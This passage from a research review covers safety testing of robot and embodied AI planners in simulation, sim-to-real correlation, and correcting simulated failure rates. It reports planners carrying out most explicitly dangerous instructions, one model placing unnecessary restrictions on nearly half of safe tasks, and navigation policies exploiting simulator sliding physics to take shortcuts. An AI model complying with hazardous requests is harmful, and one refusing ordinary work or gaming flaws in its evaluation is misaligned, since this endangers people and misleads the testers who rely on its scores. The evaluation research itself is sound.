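ReAct refused 10% of the explicitly dangerous instructions, the highest rate of any design, and most of the others refused none. MLDT, another design, carried out 69% of them as judged by GPT-4, or 54% as measured by the simulator's state. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures do not describe current models.

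A planner can also avoid causing harm by being incompetent. CoELA, for instance, completed only 16% of the dangerous tasks, but it was a poor planner in general. The harmless counterparts help to separate the two explanations. Suppose a planner completes a share *θ* of the safe tasks it accepts, and recognises the danger in a share *α* of the hazardous ones it accepts. If the two sets are equally difficult and the two abilities are independent, then

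completed hazardous tasks = *θ*(1 − *α*).

Subtracting this from *θ* gives *θα*, the share of hazardous tasks that the planner could have completed but deliberately did not. Yin and colleagues found that poor planning prevented more harm than refusals and deliberate failures combined in all nine designs, so better planning alone would make such a robot more dangerous.

### Dangerous scenes: IS-Bench

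*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) calls a hazard instruction-explicit if the instruction and general knowledge are enough to identify it, and environment-grounded if the planner must also observe the scene. An instruction to put a fork in a toaster has the first kind of hazard. An instruction to turn on a switch has the second kind if the switch powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. The paper describes existing tests as almost entirely instruction-explicit, and so little different from text-only safety tests.

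*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 161 household scenes with 388 risks, built in OmniGibson, a simulator with detailed physics. Most of the danger comes from the scene rather than the instruction. For example, the robot may be asked to cook noodles when there is a bottle of oil on the stove. Some risks appear only after the robot acts, such as a stained plate inside a closed cabinet.

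At every step, the planner receives five rendered colour views of the room, one from above and four from the sides. It also gets a list of the objects it can handle and a record of its actions, but no depth image. A real household robot would not have a ceiling camera, so it could miss a hazard that is obvious in this test.

Each safety rule has a trigger. For example, when the planner turns on the burner, the simulator checks that the oil is already gone, and later that the burner is off. A check only at the end of the task would miss a planner that contaminates an apple by putting it on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate. A task counts as safely completed only if the planner reaches the goal and satisfies every rule it triggered.

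The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, followed by the percentage completed safely, under three kinds of safety prompt.

| Model | General reminder to be careful | Prompt to list the risks first | Prompt that states the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 / 33.8 | 53.8 / 33.8 | 76.3 / 67.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 / 42.5 | 75.0 / 52.5 | 66.3 / 58.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 / 38.8 | 56.3 / 33.8 | 83.8 / 66.3 |

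With only a general reminder, GPT-4o completed most of its tasks but broke a rule in more than half of those. When asked to list the risks first, it completed fewer tasks and no more of them safely. Stating the rules doubled its safe completions. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly fail to notice risks. The results are consistent with that, but from a rule about oil near burners, the model learns both to look for the bottle and that the bottle matters. Without the rule, it may have seen the bottle but not treated it as a risk.

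A second score, the share of triggered rules that a planner satisfies, is harder to interpret. When given the rules, one Qwen model satisfied 100% of the triggered rules that apply before a risky step. But it completed fewer than 2% of its tasks, so it probably triggered very few of those rules.

Lu and colleagues also tried adding boxes around the objects in view, using positions from the simulator. A robot in a customer's kitchen would have to find the objects itself. With the boxes, the share of risks that Gemini 2.5 Pro named before planning rose from 47.8% to 65.7%. Their main results give the same 65.7% for this model, which suggests that it had the boxes in those tests too.

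IS-Bench checks whether agents follow rules but doesn't measure damage. *OopsieVerse* (2026) has 32 household tasks in two simulators that model mechanical, thermal and fluid damage, so a robot loses marks for slamming a drawer even if no rule covers it.

### The same hazard in pictures and in words

In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested how the form of the input affects the way models handle hazards. They placed six kinds of hazard in 30 AI2-THOR kitchens and gave 11 models a rendered colour picture from the robot's viewpoint. They then repeated the test with an accurate written description of the visible objects and their states added to the picture. In one task the model only had to identify the hazard, and in the other it had to remove the hazard while doing a chore.

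The table shows the percentages for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the study.

| Hazard | Recognised, picture only | Recognised, picture and text | Removed, picture only | Removed, picture and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance misuse | 28.6 | 100.0 | 14.3 | 92.9 |
| Falls and trips | 29.4 | 76.5 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Fire | 100.0 | 100.0 | 29.4 | 100.0 |
| Property damage | 21.4 | 85.7 | 7.1 | 35.7 |
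| Food spoilage | 50.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Unsanitary conditions | 85.7 | 92.9 | 35.7 | 28.6 |
| Average | 52.5 | 92.5 | 33.1 | 60.1 |

Removing the text cut the model's average score on both tasks by a little under half. Cost limited its test to 100 examples, so each row is based on fewer than 20. However, the best open model also recognised more hazards with text (60.8%) than without (39.5%).

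Poor vision explains only some of the failures. When asked about danger, Gemini recognised every fire hazard in the pictures, but it removed fewer than a third of them during a chore. Even with the description, it removed few tripping hazards. A test that only checks whether the model recognises hazards in pictures will therefore overestimate how safely the robot behaves.

A written description may also make hazards easier to notice than an image does. Lu and colleagues point out that the phrase "a plate covered with stains" reveals which detail matters. In a picture, the model would have to pick out the stains from everything else in the kitchen. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for laboratories, where models almost always found more hazards from a written outline of the objects and their relations than from an image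 alone. Having the model first write such an outline from the image also helped, so it could see some of the hazards but hadn't used that information.

### How the input determines which gap matters

Let *q* be the share of hazards that a planner notices, and *a* the share of noticed hazards that it handles safely. If it never avoids a hazard by luck, then

share handled safely = *q* × *a*.

A complete object list sets *q* to 1, so the test measures only *a*. Suppose Planner A has an *a* of 0.9 and detects half of all hazards through a camera, while Planner B has an *a* of 0.8 and detects 70%. A scores higher on object lists (90% to 80%), but B scores higher with a camera (56% to 45%).

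If the simulator gives the home robot's planner a text list of objects that includes a glass table ahead, the planner only has to avoid driving into furniture. The text would be the same whether the renderer drew the glass well, badly or not at all, so better rendering or sensor simulation cannot improve such a test.

| What the planner receives | What the test leaves out | Gap that matters most |
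|---|---|---|
| Object list from the simulator | Seeing the room | Whether a real camera could supply the same list |
| Rendered colour images | Real surfaces and camera noise | Appearance |
| Rendered colour and exact depth | Missing and false depth readings | Sensor error |
| Generated video | Exact positions, depth and labels | Whether the video shows what would really happen |

An object list can include facts that an ordinary camera would not capture. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) gives the example of a hot glass, which a robot should not hand directly to a person. OmniGibson stores object temperatures, so a simulator can easily add "hot" to a description. Some hot objects give off steam, but others look the same as cold ones. The paper recommends that future tests present such states through realistic robot observations.

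A few systems use depth to reason about danger. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) presents one that takes colour and depth from a single fixed camera, and reports experiments in a simulator and with a RealSense D435i. Such a camera's depth errors on glass and metal affect where the system places the hazard.

No study was found that tests whether planners that take colour images judge the same hazard to be equally dangerous in a photograph and in a matching render. The closest comparisons test other skills. *RealityBench* (2026) compares simulated images with approximate real equivalents for tasks such as reading a tape measure, and *ENACT* (2025) varies the realism of images in a test of how well models understand changes in a scene.

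### Testing robots in generated video

A video generator can replace the renderer. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, December 2025) describes such a system at Google DeepMind. The researchers continued training Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, on recordings of robots. Given the current views from a robot's four cameras and the robot's next movements, the model predicts what the cameras will show. The robot's control program uses the predicted images to compute the movements that follow, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and decide whether the robot succeeded.

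The robot has two arms and works at a table. The team first compared eight versions of its control program on five familiar tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but its success rates were lower than the real robot's.

The team created conditions outside the robot's training data by using an image-editing model to alter the overhead camera's picture and a version of Veo to generate the other three views. Each edit introduced one of four things: a coloured cloth in the background, a small soft toy on the table, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to pick up. The team then recreated the edited scenes with real objects as closely as it could, and ran more than 1,600 real trials across the familiar and altered conditions.

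For the best control program, the simulator predicted that soft toys would matter least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most, and the real trials supported this. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, though the predictions were again too low. If the correlation covers only the four conditions, it is weak evidence, because four unrelated pairs of normally distributed numbers would have a correlation of at least 0.86 about 7% of the time. The simulator could also compare five versions of the program under each change, but it did so less well for unfamiliar objects, partly because every version usually failed.

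The video also showed why the robot failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a familiar banana instead. An engineer can use that information even if the predicted failure rate is wrong.

For the safety tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro selected scenes in which the danger was clear only from the picture and the request together. In one generated video, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop while scissors were lying on it. The team repeated these scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour.

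This is good evidence that the simulator can find real faults. But Choromanski and colleagues report examples without rates, so readers cannot tell how many of its warnings were false. Repeating only the failures the simulator found also cannot reveal the dangers it missed.

### What a video generator does not know

A renderer starts from a scene file, so it can output the exact distance between a gripper and a hand, and a program can count collisions. A video generator produces only plausible colour images, without exact geometry, depth or labels, so people had to score the robot videos. It can also break the continuity of the scene, as in one Veo video where a new object appears while the gripper is handling something else. Choromanski and colleagues say that contact with small objects is still difficult to simulate.

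Wang and colleagues could reuse the original scene's labels for their repainted warehouse videos, but a fully generated scene has no original to take labels from.

Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had to do much of the labelling for *EmbodiSafety* themselves. They used another video generator, Seedance 2.5, to depict hazards in homes, workplaces and public places, because real recordings of such events are rare and staging them is unsafe. A written script specified what each video should show, but the videos did not always match it. A language model therefore checked the frames for missing or misplaced objects. Experts then reviewed 1,697 examples, correcting 71 and removing 65.

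The finished test has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images. A model must choose a suitable response, such as refusing or asking a question, then identify the risk and propose a workable action. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences. It never agreed to a harmful request, but it put unnecessary restrictions on 49% of the safe single-image tasks, so a home robot using it would often stop or ask for help when nothing was wrong.

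A generator might produce more convincing reflections on a glass table than a simple renderer, because it was trained on real video. But if the home robot appears to stop just short of the table, its makers cannot look up the remaining distance. They would have to estimate it from the generated picture with a depth model, which may be inaccurate on glass.

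## Comparing simulated and real results in the same rooms

A simulated test can expose a robot's faults, but that doesn't show how close its simulated scores are to real ones. Running the same test in a real room and a simulated replica measures the difference directly. The furniture, routes and robot software match, so any difference in the results must come from rendering, sensors, physics, errors in the replica, or chance.

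### The replica experiment

Researchers first scan a room and turn the scan into a mesh or a splat, as is done for the scanned-room datasets. They choose starting points and goals, mark them at the same coordinates in the replica and the real room, and run several models from each starting point. Each model gets one score in the replica and one in the real room.

Faults in the scan, such as a missing glass tabletop, show up as differences between the simulated and real runs. The home robot's makers can then check where the runs diverged and find the missing surface, which they could not do by comparing generated houses with unrelated homes.

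If model *i* scores *s*ᵢ in simulation and *r*ᵢ in reality, and *s̄* and *r̄* are the averages over all models, then the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient is

SRCC = Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / √[ Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)² × Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)² ].

It runs from −1 to 1. A second measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), looks only at pairs of models that the simulator puts in the wrong order:

MMRV = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ |*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ| *w*ᵢⱼ.

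Here *n* is the number of models, and *w*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulated and real results disagree about whether model *i* is worse than model *j*, and 0 otherwise. To compute MMRV, we take the largest gap in real performance between each model and any model it is misranked against, then average these gaps over all the models. MMRV is zero when the simulated order matches the real one.

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds simulated copies of tabletop scenes from video. In a trash disposal task, three robot control programs succeeded in 48%, 20% and 0% of real trials but only 4%, 0% and 0% of simulated ones. The second and third programs tied in simulation, although they differed by 20 points in reality. The MMRV formula assigns those 20 points to the third program and none to the others, so the average is 20/3 = 6.7 points, or 0.067.

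The correlation for this task is 0.91, even though the simulator put the best program's success rate at 4% instead of 48%. An error that shrinks all the scores hardly changes the SRCC, and one that shifts them all by the same amount doesn't change it at all.

In the other tasks, the correlation was a poor guide to the size of the error. On four easier tasks, the average correlation was 0.92 and the simulated success rates were off by an average of 9 percentage points. On three harder tasks, the average correlation was almost the same, at 0.90, but the average error was 36 points. For stacking dishware, one of the harder tasks, real success rates of 100%, 100% and 40% fell to 34%, 64% and 0% in simulation. Clearing a table had the lowest correlation, at 0.81, but an average error of only 10 points. The paired scores are therefore more useful than the correlation to anyone who needs an absolute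 rate.

### Nine navigation models in one laboratory

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) introduced the SRCC in *Sim2Real Predictivity* and ran the first experiment of this kind. They used a small wheeled robot, the LoCoBot, in a laboratory room of 6.5 by 10 metres, with cardboard obstacles in three arrangements from easy to hard. They scanned each arrangement from about seven camera positions, which took roughly 10 minutes, and loaded the resulting meshes into Habitat.

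The robot received the goal's position relative to itself. At each step it could turn 30 degrees, move forward 25 centimetres or stop. A run counted as a success if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal, in at most 200 steps and with at most 40 collisions. A lidar tracked the robot's position with an average error of about 7 centimetres.

The nine models shared one network design. Three of them received depth, three received colour, and three received depth that another network had estimated from colour. Within each group, the models had trained in simulators with different settings. Each model attempted each of five routes three times in each of the three arrangements, which made 45 real runs per model and 405 in all. Repeating these runs in the replica brought the total to 810. The real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated ones took less than a minute.

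At first the replica used nearly the same settings as a 2019 navigation competition in Habitat. Success rates in the replica had an SRCC of 0.18 with real success rates. All but one of the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely.

Kadian and colleagues traced much of the mismatch to how the simulator handled collisions. When the simulated robot hit an obstacle, it slid along it, as characters do in many video games, and the models had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The shortcuts failed on the real robot because its bump sensors make it stop on contact. When the team switched sliding off in the replica, the SRCC for success rose to 0.844.

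The images were identical in both settings, so this flaw was in the collision physics. Better rendering would not have fixed it.

The paper gives individual scores only for a second measure, success weighted by path length (SPL). A failed run scores 0, and a successful run scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. Sliding also corrupted SPL, because the simulator counted each slide as a straight line, even when that line passed through a wall. In the table, "training noise" is the amount of random error in the robot's simulated movements during training.

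| Input | Training noise | Sliding in training | Real SPL | Replica SPL, sliding on | Replica SPL, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.5 | Off | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Depth | 1.0 | Off | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Depth | 0.0 | On | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Estimated depth | 0.5 | Off | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Estimated depth | 1.0 | Off | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Estimated depth | 0.0 | On | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
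| Colour | 0.5 | Off | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Colour | 1.0 | Off | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Colour | 0.0 | On | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The SRCC for SPL rose from 0.603 to 0.875 when sliding was off, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 9 to 5 out of 36. Applying the MMRV formula to the rounded scores gives 0.11 with sliding and 0.04 without. The average error in SPL also fell, from 0.14 to 0.05.

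With sliding off, most of the remaining error was in the three models that used estimated depth. The replica underestimated the performance of all three, by 0.13 on average, while the average error for the other six models was 0.02. One possible reason is that the depth-estimation network is less accurate on the replica's images than on a real camera's. If so, the replica would be a fair test among the depth and colour models, but it would be biased against any model that estimates depth.

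Kadian and colleagues also damaged the replica on purpose. Removing 5% of the mesh's triangles lowered the SRCC by 23%. They do not say which SRCC they mean, but a 23% drop from 0.844 would leave about 0.65. Missing triangles change both what the robot sees and what it can bump into, so the test doesn't separate the two effects.

The cardboard boxes limit what the experiment shows about the glass table. The team chose them because both the camera and the lidar could sense them easily. Chairs and tables would have been harder to sense, because the lidar scans at one height and would have detected only their legs. The success rate is also a poor measure of safety, because a run with 40 collisions could still count as a success.

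### How much nine models can show

An SRCC from nine models is a rough estimate. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate confidence interval. It first converts the correlation *r* to

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3). With nine models this is 1/√6 = 0.41, so the 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.41 = 0.80 on either side of *z*. Converting the ends back gives the interval for the correlation.

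| SRCC for success | *z* | Interval for *z* | Interval for SRCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (sliding on) | 0.18 | −0.62 to 0.98 | −0.55 to 0.75 |
| 0.844 (sliding off) | 1.24 | 0.43 to 2.04 | 0.41 to 0.97 |

The intervals overlap, so the replica's predictive power may have changed much less than it appears, but the overlap does not prove that it stayed the same. Both correlations use the same nine models and the same real runs, so they share much of their random error. Williams's test accounts for this shared error and can be run on the published SPL scores. If sliding made no difference to how well the replica predicts real SPL, a gap as large as the one between 0.603 and 0.875 would still arise about 14% of the time.

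Even these calculations are somewhat generous, because they treat the nine models as independent draws from a normal distribution. The models are closely related, and success rates clustered near 100% are not normally distributed.

Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of movement noise, and reported the one with the highest SRCC. They selected and scored it on the same models in the same room. Picking the best of 22 noisy results usually produces a number that is too high, so a fair test would need new models in a new room.

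The sliding fault is well established, despite the doubt about the 0.844 figure. The team discovered the fault before running the search, and the winning combination differs from the original only in sliding. They also tested the models in simulated versions of other buildings. Switching sliding off there lowered the average SPL by 0.27 for the three models trained with sliding, which could have learned to exploit it, and by 0.17 for the six trained without it.

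More models would narrow the confidence interval. With 32, an SRCC of 0.844 would have a lower limit of about 0.70. The home robot's makers could keep old versions of the software, since each one can serve as another model in the comparison.

### Searching six real homes

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compares three methods for getting a robot to find objects, such as a bed or a toilet, in six real homes it had never seen. The classical method maps the home with a depth camera and sends the robot to the nearest unexplored area. The modular method also maps the home but uses a learned component to choose where to look next. The end-to-end method uses one large network to turn images directly into movements.

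Each method made 60 searches. The paper reports that the modular method's success rate rose from 81% in simulation to 90% in the homes, the classical method's rose from 78% to 80%, and the end-to-end method's fell from 77% to 23%.

The last pair of figures appears to combine two different policies (robot control programs). Gervet and colleagues trained four end-to-end policies. Policy 1 scored 77% on the simulated benchmark, but the team tested Policy 4 in the six homes. The like-for-like fall is therefore Policy 4's, from 48% in simulation to 23% in the homes.

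The end-to-end method still performs poorly after the correction. The team also scanned one home and ran ten matching searches with all four policies in both the replica and the real rooms. Policy 1 did even worse in this test than in the headline result.

| Method | Success in replica | Success in real home |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, Policy 1 | 80% | 0% |
| End-to-end, Policy 2 | 70% | 0% |
| End-to-end, Policy 3 | 60% | 10% |
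| End-to-end, Policy 4 | 50% | 30% |
| Modular | 80% | 90% |
| Classical | 80% | 90% |

The correlation between replica and real scores is 0.41 across all six rows but −0.91 across the four end-to-end policies. An engineer choosing among those four by replica score would have picked one that found nothing in the real rooms. The exact order is uncertain, because with ten searches each, a difference as large as that between 0% and 30% would arise by chance about one time in five. The fall from 80% to 0% is far too large to attribute to chance.

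The images were a large part of the problem. Policies 1 and 2 used a network trained to outline objects in simulated images, while Policies 3 and 4 used one trained on real photographs. When the team tested such networks separately, the one trained in simulation scored an mAP of 45 on simulated images and 10 on real ones. The modular and classical methods also used a network trained on photographs, but they turned its output into a simple floor map, which looked much the same in simulation and reality.

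The paper's own SRCC values should be interpreted with caution. Gervet and colleagues calculated one for each method across the ten searches, whereas the original measure compares different models. They list 0.20 for Policy 1, but this policy failed every real search, and a Pearson correlation is undefined when one set of results never varies. Five of the six printed values are consistent with a simpler measure, the share of searches that ended the same way in the simulated and real rooms.

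That share is 0.70 for the modular method. The method failed two searches in the replica and one in the real home, and the paper reports that these were different searches. If so, the true Pearson correlation is about −0.17. The success rate in the replica was close to the real one, but the replica did not show which search would fail in the real home.

The causes of failure differed too. In the six homes, the modular method failed six times. Five of those failures came from the depth camera: a television's reflection spoiled the map in two cases, and noisy depth spoiled it in three, for example by closing an open doorway. None of the six came from failing to recognise an object. In the simulated benchmark, which has perfect depth, more than half of the failures came from recognition errors, often because the scan had made an object hard to recognise. Most of the rest came from faults in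 the map of walkable floor.

Engineers relying on a replica test would therefore have worked on object recognition, which was not causing failures in real homes, and would not have known about the televisions. Adding some depth noise is not necessarily enough. When the team trained an end-to-end policy with Habitat's standard indoor noise, the policy performed worse in the real world, which suggests that the noise did not match their camera's.

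The 90% success rate also includes many searches in which the robot hit something. Gervet and colleagues stopped a search only after more than 20 collisions. According to their list of individual searches, the modular robot completed only 6 of its 54 successful searches without a recorded collision, and one success included 14. Makers who want to know how often their robot hits the glass table would have to count collisions in both the simulated and the real room, because a comparison of success rates could look excellent even if the robot was damaging furniture.

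### Robot arms and reconstructed tables

More recent replica experiments mostly involve robot arms working at a table. The control programs are usually large networks that take camera images and a written instruction as input. They are trained mainly on recordings of real robots, so the simulator differs more from their training data than the real setup does.

In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reconstructed six real scenes as splats from short videos and tested robots on tasks such as putting food in a bowl. They gave robots partial credit for reaching or lifting the right object. The correlation between simulated and real scores, calculated separately for each scene, averaged 0.9 and was never below 0.81.

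To get this agreement, the team first fine-tuned every control program briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes. Without that step, the correlation was too low to rank the programs. The fine-tuning is meant to adapt a program to rendered images without teaching it the test tasks. This complicates safety testing because the makers would be testing an altered version of the software they intend to ship. They would have to check that the fine-tuning had not removed or added the failures they were looking for.

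Jain and colleagues also tested physics and images separately, using one control program on three tasks. Performance did not drop when the program received real images and the simulator determined how the arm moved, but it dropped by about 25% when the program received simulated images and controlled the real arm. The sliding robots showed the reverse pattern. They had trained in simulation long enough to learn to exploit a flaw in its physics, while this program had trained on real images and did worse on rendered ones. A tester should probably suspect the physics first if the robot trained in simulation, and the images first if it trained on real recordings.

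SimFoundry produced correlations averaging 0.911 over seven tasks, with an average MMRV of 0.018 and no simulator-specific fine-tuning. When Ranawaka and colleagues ran the same programs in PolaRiS, the average correlation was 0.59 lower. They skipped the fine-tuning there too, although PolaRiS's developers consider it necessary. All the programs scored zero on the trash task in PolaRiS, so the correlation for that task is undefined, and leaving it out of the average makes PolaRiS look slightly better.

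Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOSNAP*, reconstruct a scene from a single photograph. They report a correlation of 0.887 and an MMRV of 0.0066 across ten tasks, all using one type of control program fine-tuned on real demonstrations. The correlation shows that the simulator can be used to rank tasks by difficulty for this type of program, but not whether it can be used to rank different programs. Simulated success rates for individual tasks could still be far from the real ones, as with one task that had a success rate of 50% in reality and 73% in the replica.

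The table gives the approximate 95% interval for a single correlation in each study, by the same calculation as before.

| Study | Points in each correlation | Real trials | Correlation | Interval for one correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadian and colleagues | 9 models | 45 per model | 0.844 (success) | 0.41 to 0.97 |
| Jain and colleagues | 4 programs named in the text, 5 in a list of settings | 20 per program and scene | 0.9 on average over 6 scenes | −0.45 to 1.00 with 4 programs |
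| Ranawaka and colleagues, easier tasks | 5 programs | Probably 25 per program and task | 0.81 to 0.995 | −0.25 to 0.99 for the lowest |
| Ranawaka and colleagues, harder tasks | 3 programs | Probably 25 per program and task | 0.88 to 0.92 | None, because *n* − 3 is zero |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 tasks | 30 per task | 0.887 | 0.58 to 0.97 |

The figure of 25 trials is inferred from the real success rates in SimFoundry, which are all multiples of 4%. Three programs are too few to give a reliable correlation, since three unrelated pairs of normally distributed numbers would have a correlation of at least 0.88 about 16% of the time. Correlations were high in all six PolaRiS scenes and all seven SimFoundry tasks, which is more persuasive than any single value. But the same few programs were tested in every scene, so the evidence that the method would work for a new program is weaker than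 the number of trials suggests.

None of these tabletop studies would answer the question about the glass table either. The SimFoundry pipeline assumes that objects rest on a single flat surface, and its default tool for generating 3D objects does not support transparency, though users can switch to one that does. The control programs in SimFoundry and PolaRiS also did not navigate around furniture.

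### Does agreement extend to unfamiliar conditions?

Results in a simulated replica can match those in the real room on ordinary tasks because these tasks are easy to model. Safety tests mostly concern cases that are harder to model, and a high correlation on tasks with cups and bowls might not hold there.

"Unseen" can mislead in this literature. When Jain and colleagues describe good agreement in unseen environments, they mean scenes that were absent from the simulated fine-tuning data. The tasks and objects in those scenes are still ordinary.

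SimFoundry includes a small comparison that comes closer. Ranawaka and colleagues reconstructed one cluttered scene, generated simulated demonstrations of 13 tasks in it, and used them to fine-tune two versions of a control program. They tested both versions and the original program on those 13 tasks and on 7 held-out tasks. The table gives success rates.

| Control program | Replica, 13 tasks | Replica, 7 held-out | Real, 13 tasks | Real, 7 held-out |
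|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, already adapted to this robot | 30% | 37% | 28% | 26% |
| General version, fine-tuned | 51% | 45% | 45% | 29% |
| Robot-specific version, fine-tuned | 61% | 33% | 46% | 26% |

The replica's results were off by an average of 8 points on the 13 tasks and 11 points on the held-out ones. The difference in difficulty between the two sets was also too small in the replica, where the general version lost 6 points on the held-out tasks, compared with 16 in reality.

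Part of that change may come from a difference in difficulty between the two sets of tasks rather than from familiarity. The original program did not train on the generated demonstrations of either set, so its change gives a rough measure of that difference. It gained 7 points on the held-out tasks in the replica and lost 2 in reality. Relative to those changes, the general version lost 13 points in the replica and 14 in reality, while the robot-specific version lost 35 in the replica and 18 in reality. One explanation is that the robot-specific version had adapted to quirks of the simulator, which raised its score on the 13 tasks more in the replica than in reality.

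This is only weak evidence because it comes from three programs in one scene. The held-out tasks also used the same sort of tabletop and similar objects, so they tested new instructions more than new conditions. The Veo simulator evaluation tested unfamiliar objects both in simulation and in reality, but its simulation was generated video instead of a replica.

Zhang and colleagues ran the real-world half of a more direct experiment. They changed six conditions one at a time, including the lighting, the table's texture and the camera's position. For the program fine-tuned only on real data, average success fell from 32.7% to 26.3% under different lighting, to 13.3% when they moved the camera, and to 5.7% when the arm started in a different position. They did not report results for the same changes in the replicas. Those results would show whether moving the camera in the simulator also lowers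 success about three times as much as changing the lighting, and whether the same tasks are affected.

The home robot's makers could test it in a few living rooms and in simulated replicas of them. In each room and its replica, they would test every combination of table, lighting and software version, using an ordinary wooden table and a glass one of the same size, bright and dim light, and several versions of the software. They should keep the results for wood and glass separate, because if nine approaches in ten are to wooden tables, the overall correlation between simulated and real results can be high even when the replica fails completely on glass.

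## Estimating a real failure rate from simulated tests

The home robot's makers can run some approaches to the glass table in both a replica and the real room, then use the differences in results to correct the collision rate from thousands of simulated approaches.

### Correcting the simulated rate

Let *x* be 1 if a simulated approach ends in a collision and 0 if it doesn't, and let *y* be the same for a real approach. The makers run *N* approaches only in simulation and another *n* in both. Their estimate of the real rate is the simulated rate plus the average difference in the pairs:

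*r̂* = (1/*N*) Σⱼ *x*ⱼ + (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ).

In the earlier notation, where *b* is the error that rendering adds, the second term estimates −*b*. The estimate is right on average even if the simulator is badly biased, as long as the makers draw both sets of approaches at random from the same range of rooms, tables and lighting. Its variance is

Var(*r̂*) = Var(*x*)/*N* + Var(*y* − *x*)/*n*.

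With thousands of simulated trials, the first part of the variance is close to zero. The second part depends on how often an approach ends differently in simulation and in reality. An estimate from real trials alone would have a variance of Var(*y*)/*n*, so the simulator helps only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results do.

The table gives two invented cases. In both, 2,000 simulated approaches have a collision rate of 4%, and the makers run another 100 approaches as pairs.

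| | Outcomes mostly match | Outcomes mostly differ |
|---|---|---|
| Collision in both | 4 | 1 |
| Collision only in reality | 1 | 7 |
| Collision only in simulation | 0 | 3 |
| No collision in either | 95 | 89 |
| Corrected estimate | 5% | 8% |
| Standard error of corrected estimate | 1.1 points | 3.2 points |
| Standard error from the 100 real trials alone | 2.2 points | 2.7 points |

In the first case, the difference *y* − *x* is 1 in one pair and 0 in the other 99, so its variance is 0.0099. The variance of the estimate is 0.0384/2,000 + 0.0099/100 = 0.000118, which gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. Real trials alone would need about 400 approaches to match that precision. In the second case, the corrected estimate is still unbiased, but the simulator adds more noise than it removes, so the makers would have had a more precise estimate from the real trials alone.

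Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) name the two kinds of mismatch in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of research on road vehicles. A simulator creates false confidence when it fails to expose a real failure, and a false alarm when it reports a failure that does not happen in reality. The correction depends only on the difference between the two counts. If five approaches failed only in reality and five only in simulation, the correction would be zero and the simulated failure rate would match the real one, even though the simulator got ten approaches wrong. An engineer who wants to use simulated collisions to find faults therefore needs all four counts: approaches that failed in both settings, in neither, only in simulation, and only in reality.

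### Giving the simulator less weight

The makers can limit the harm in the second case by applying only part of the correction:

*r̂*_w = *ȳ* + *w* (*x̄*_N − *x̄*_n),

where *ȳ* is the real rate in the pairs, *x̄*_n the simulated rate in the same pairs and *x̄*_N the rate in the other simulated trials. A weight *w* of 1 gives the full correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. Statisticians call this method control variates. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply it to robots and give the best weight and the variance that results:

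*w* = [*N*/(*N* + *n*)] × Cov(*x*, *y*)/Var(*x*),

Var(*r̂*_w) = [1 − *ρ*² *N*/(*N* + *n*)] × Var(*y*)/*n*.

Here *ρ* is the correlation between simulated and real outcomes across single trials of one model, whereas the SRCC compares models. In the first invented case, *ρ* is 0.89 and the best weight is 0.94, so using it makes little difference. In the second, *ρ* is 0.13 and the best weight is 0.17, which lowers the standard error from 3.2 points to 2.7, about the same as for real trials alone.

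The full correction is studied separately as prediction-powered inference (PPI), which statisticians developed to combine many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. When the simulated and real rates are similar and *N* is large, the full correction helps only if *ρ* is above roughly 0.5. *PPI++* (2023) adds the adjustable weight and describes the result as never worse than using the real data alone. That holds for the best weight, but the makers have to estimate it from their pairs. Their estimate would be rough because they have only eight real collisions, and only one of those also happened in simulation.

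With unlimited simulation and the best weight, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation *ρ*. A *ρ* of 0.5 therefore reduces the variance by only 25%, while a *ρ* of 0.9 reduces it by 81%.

### When a single collision decides the result

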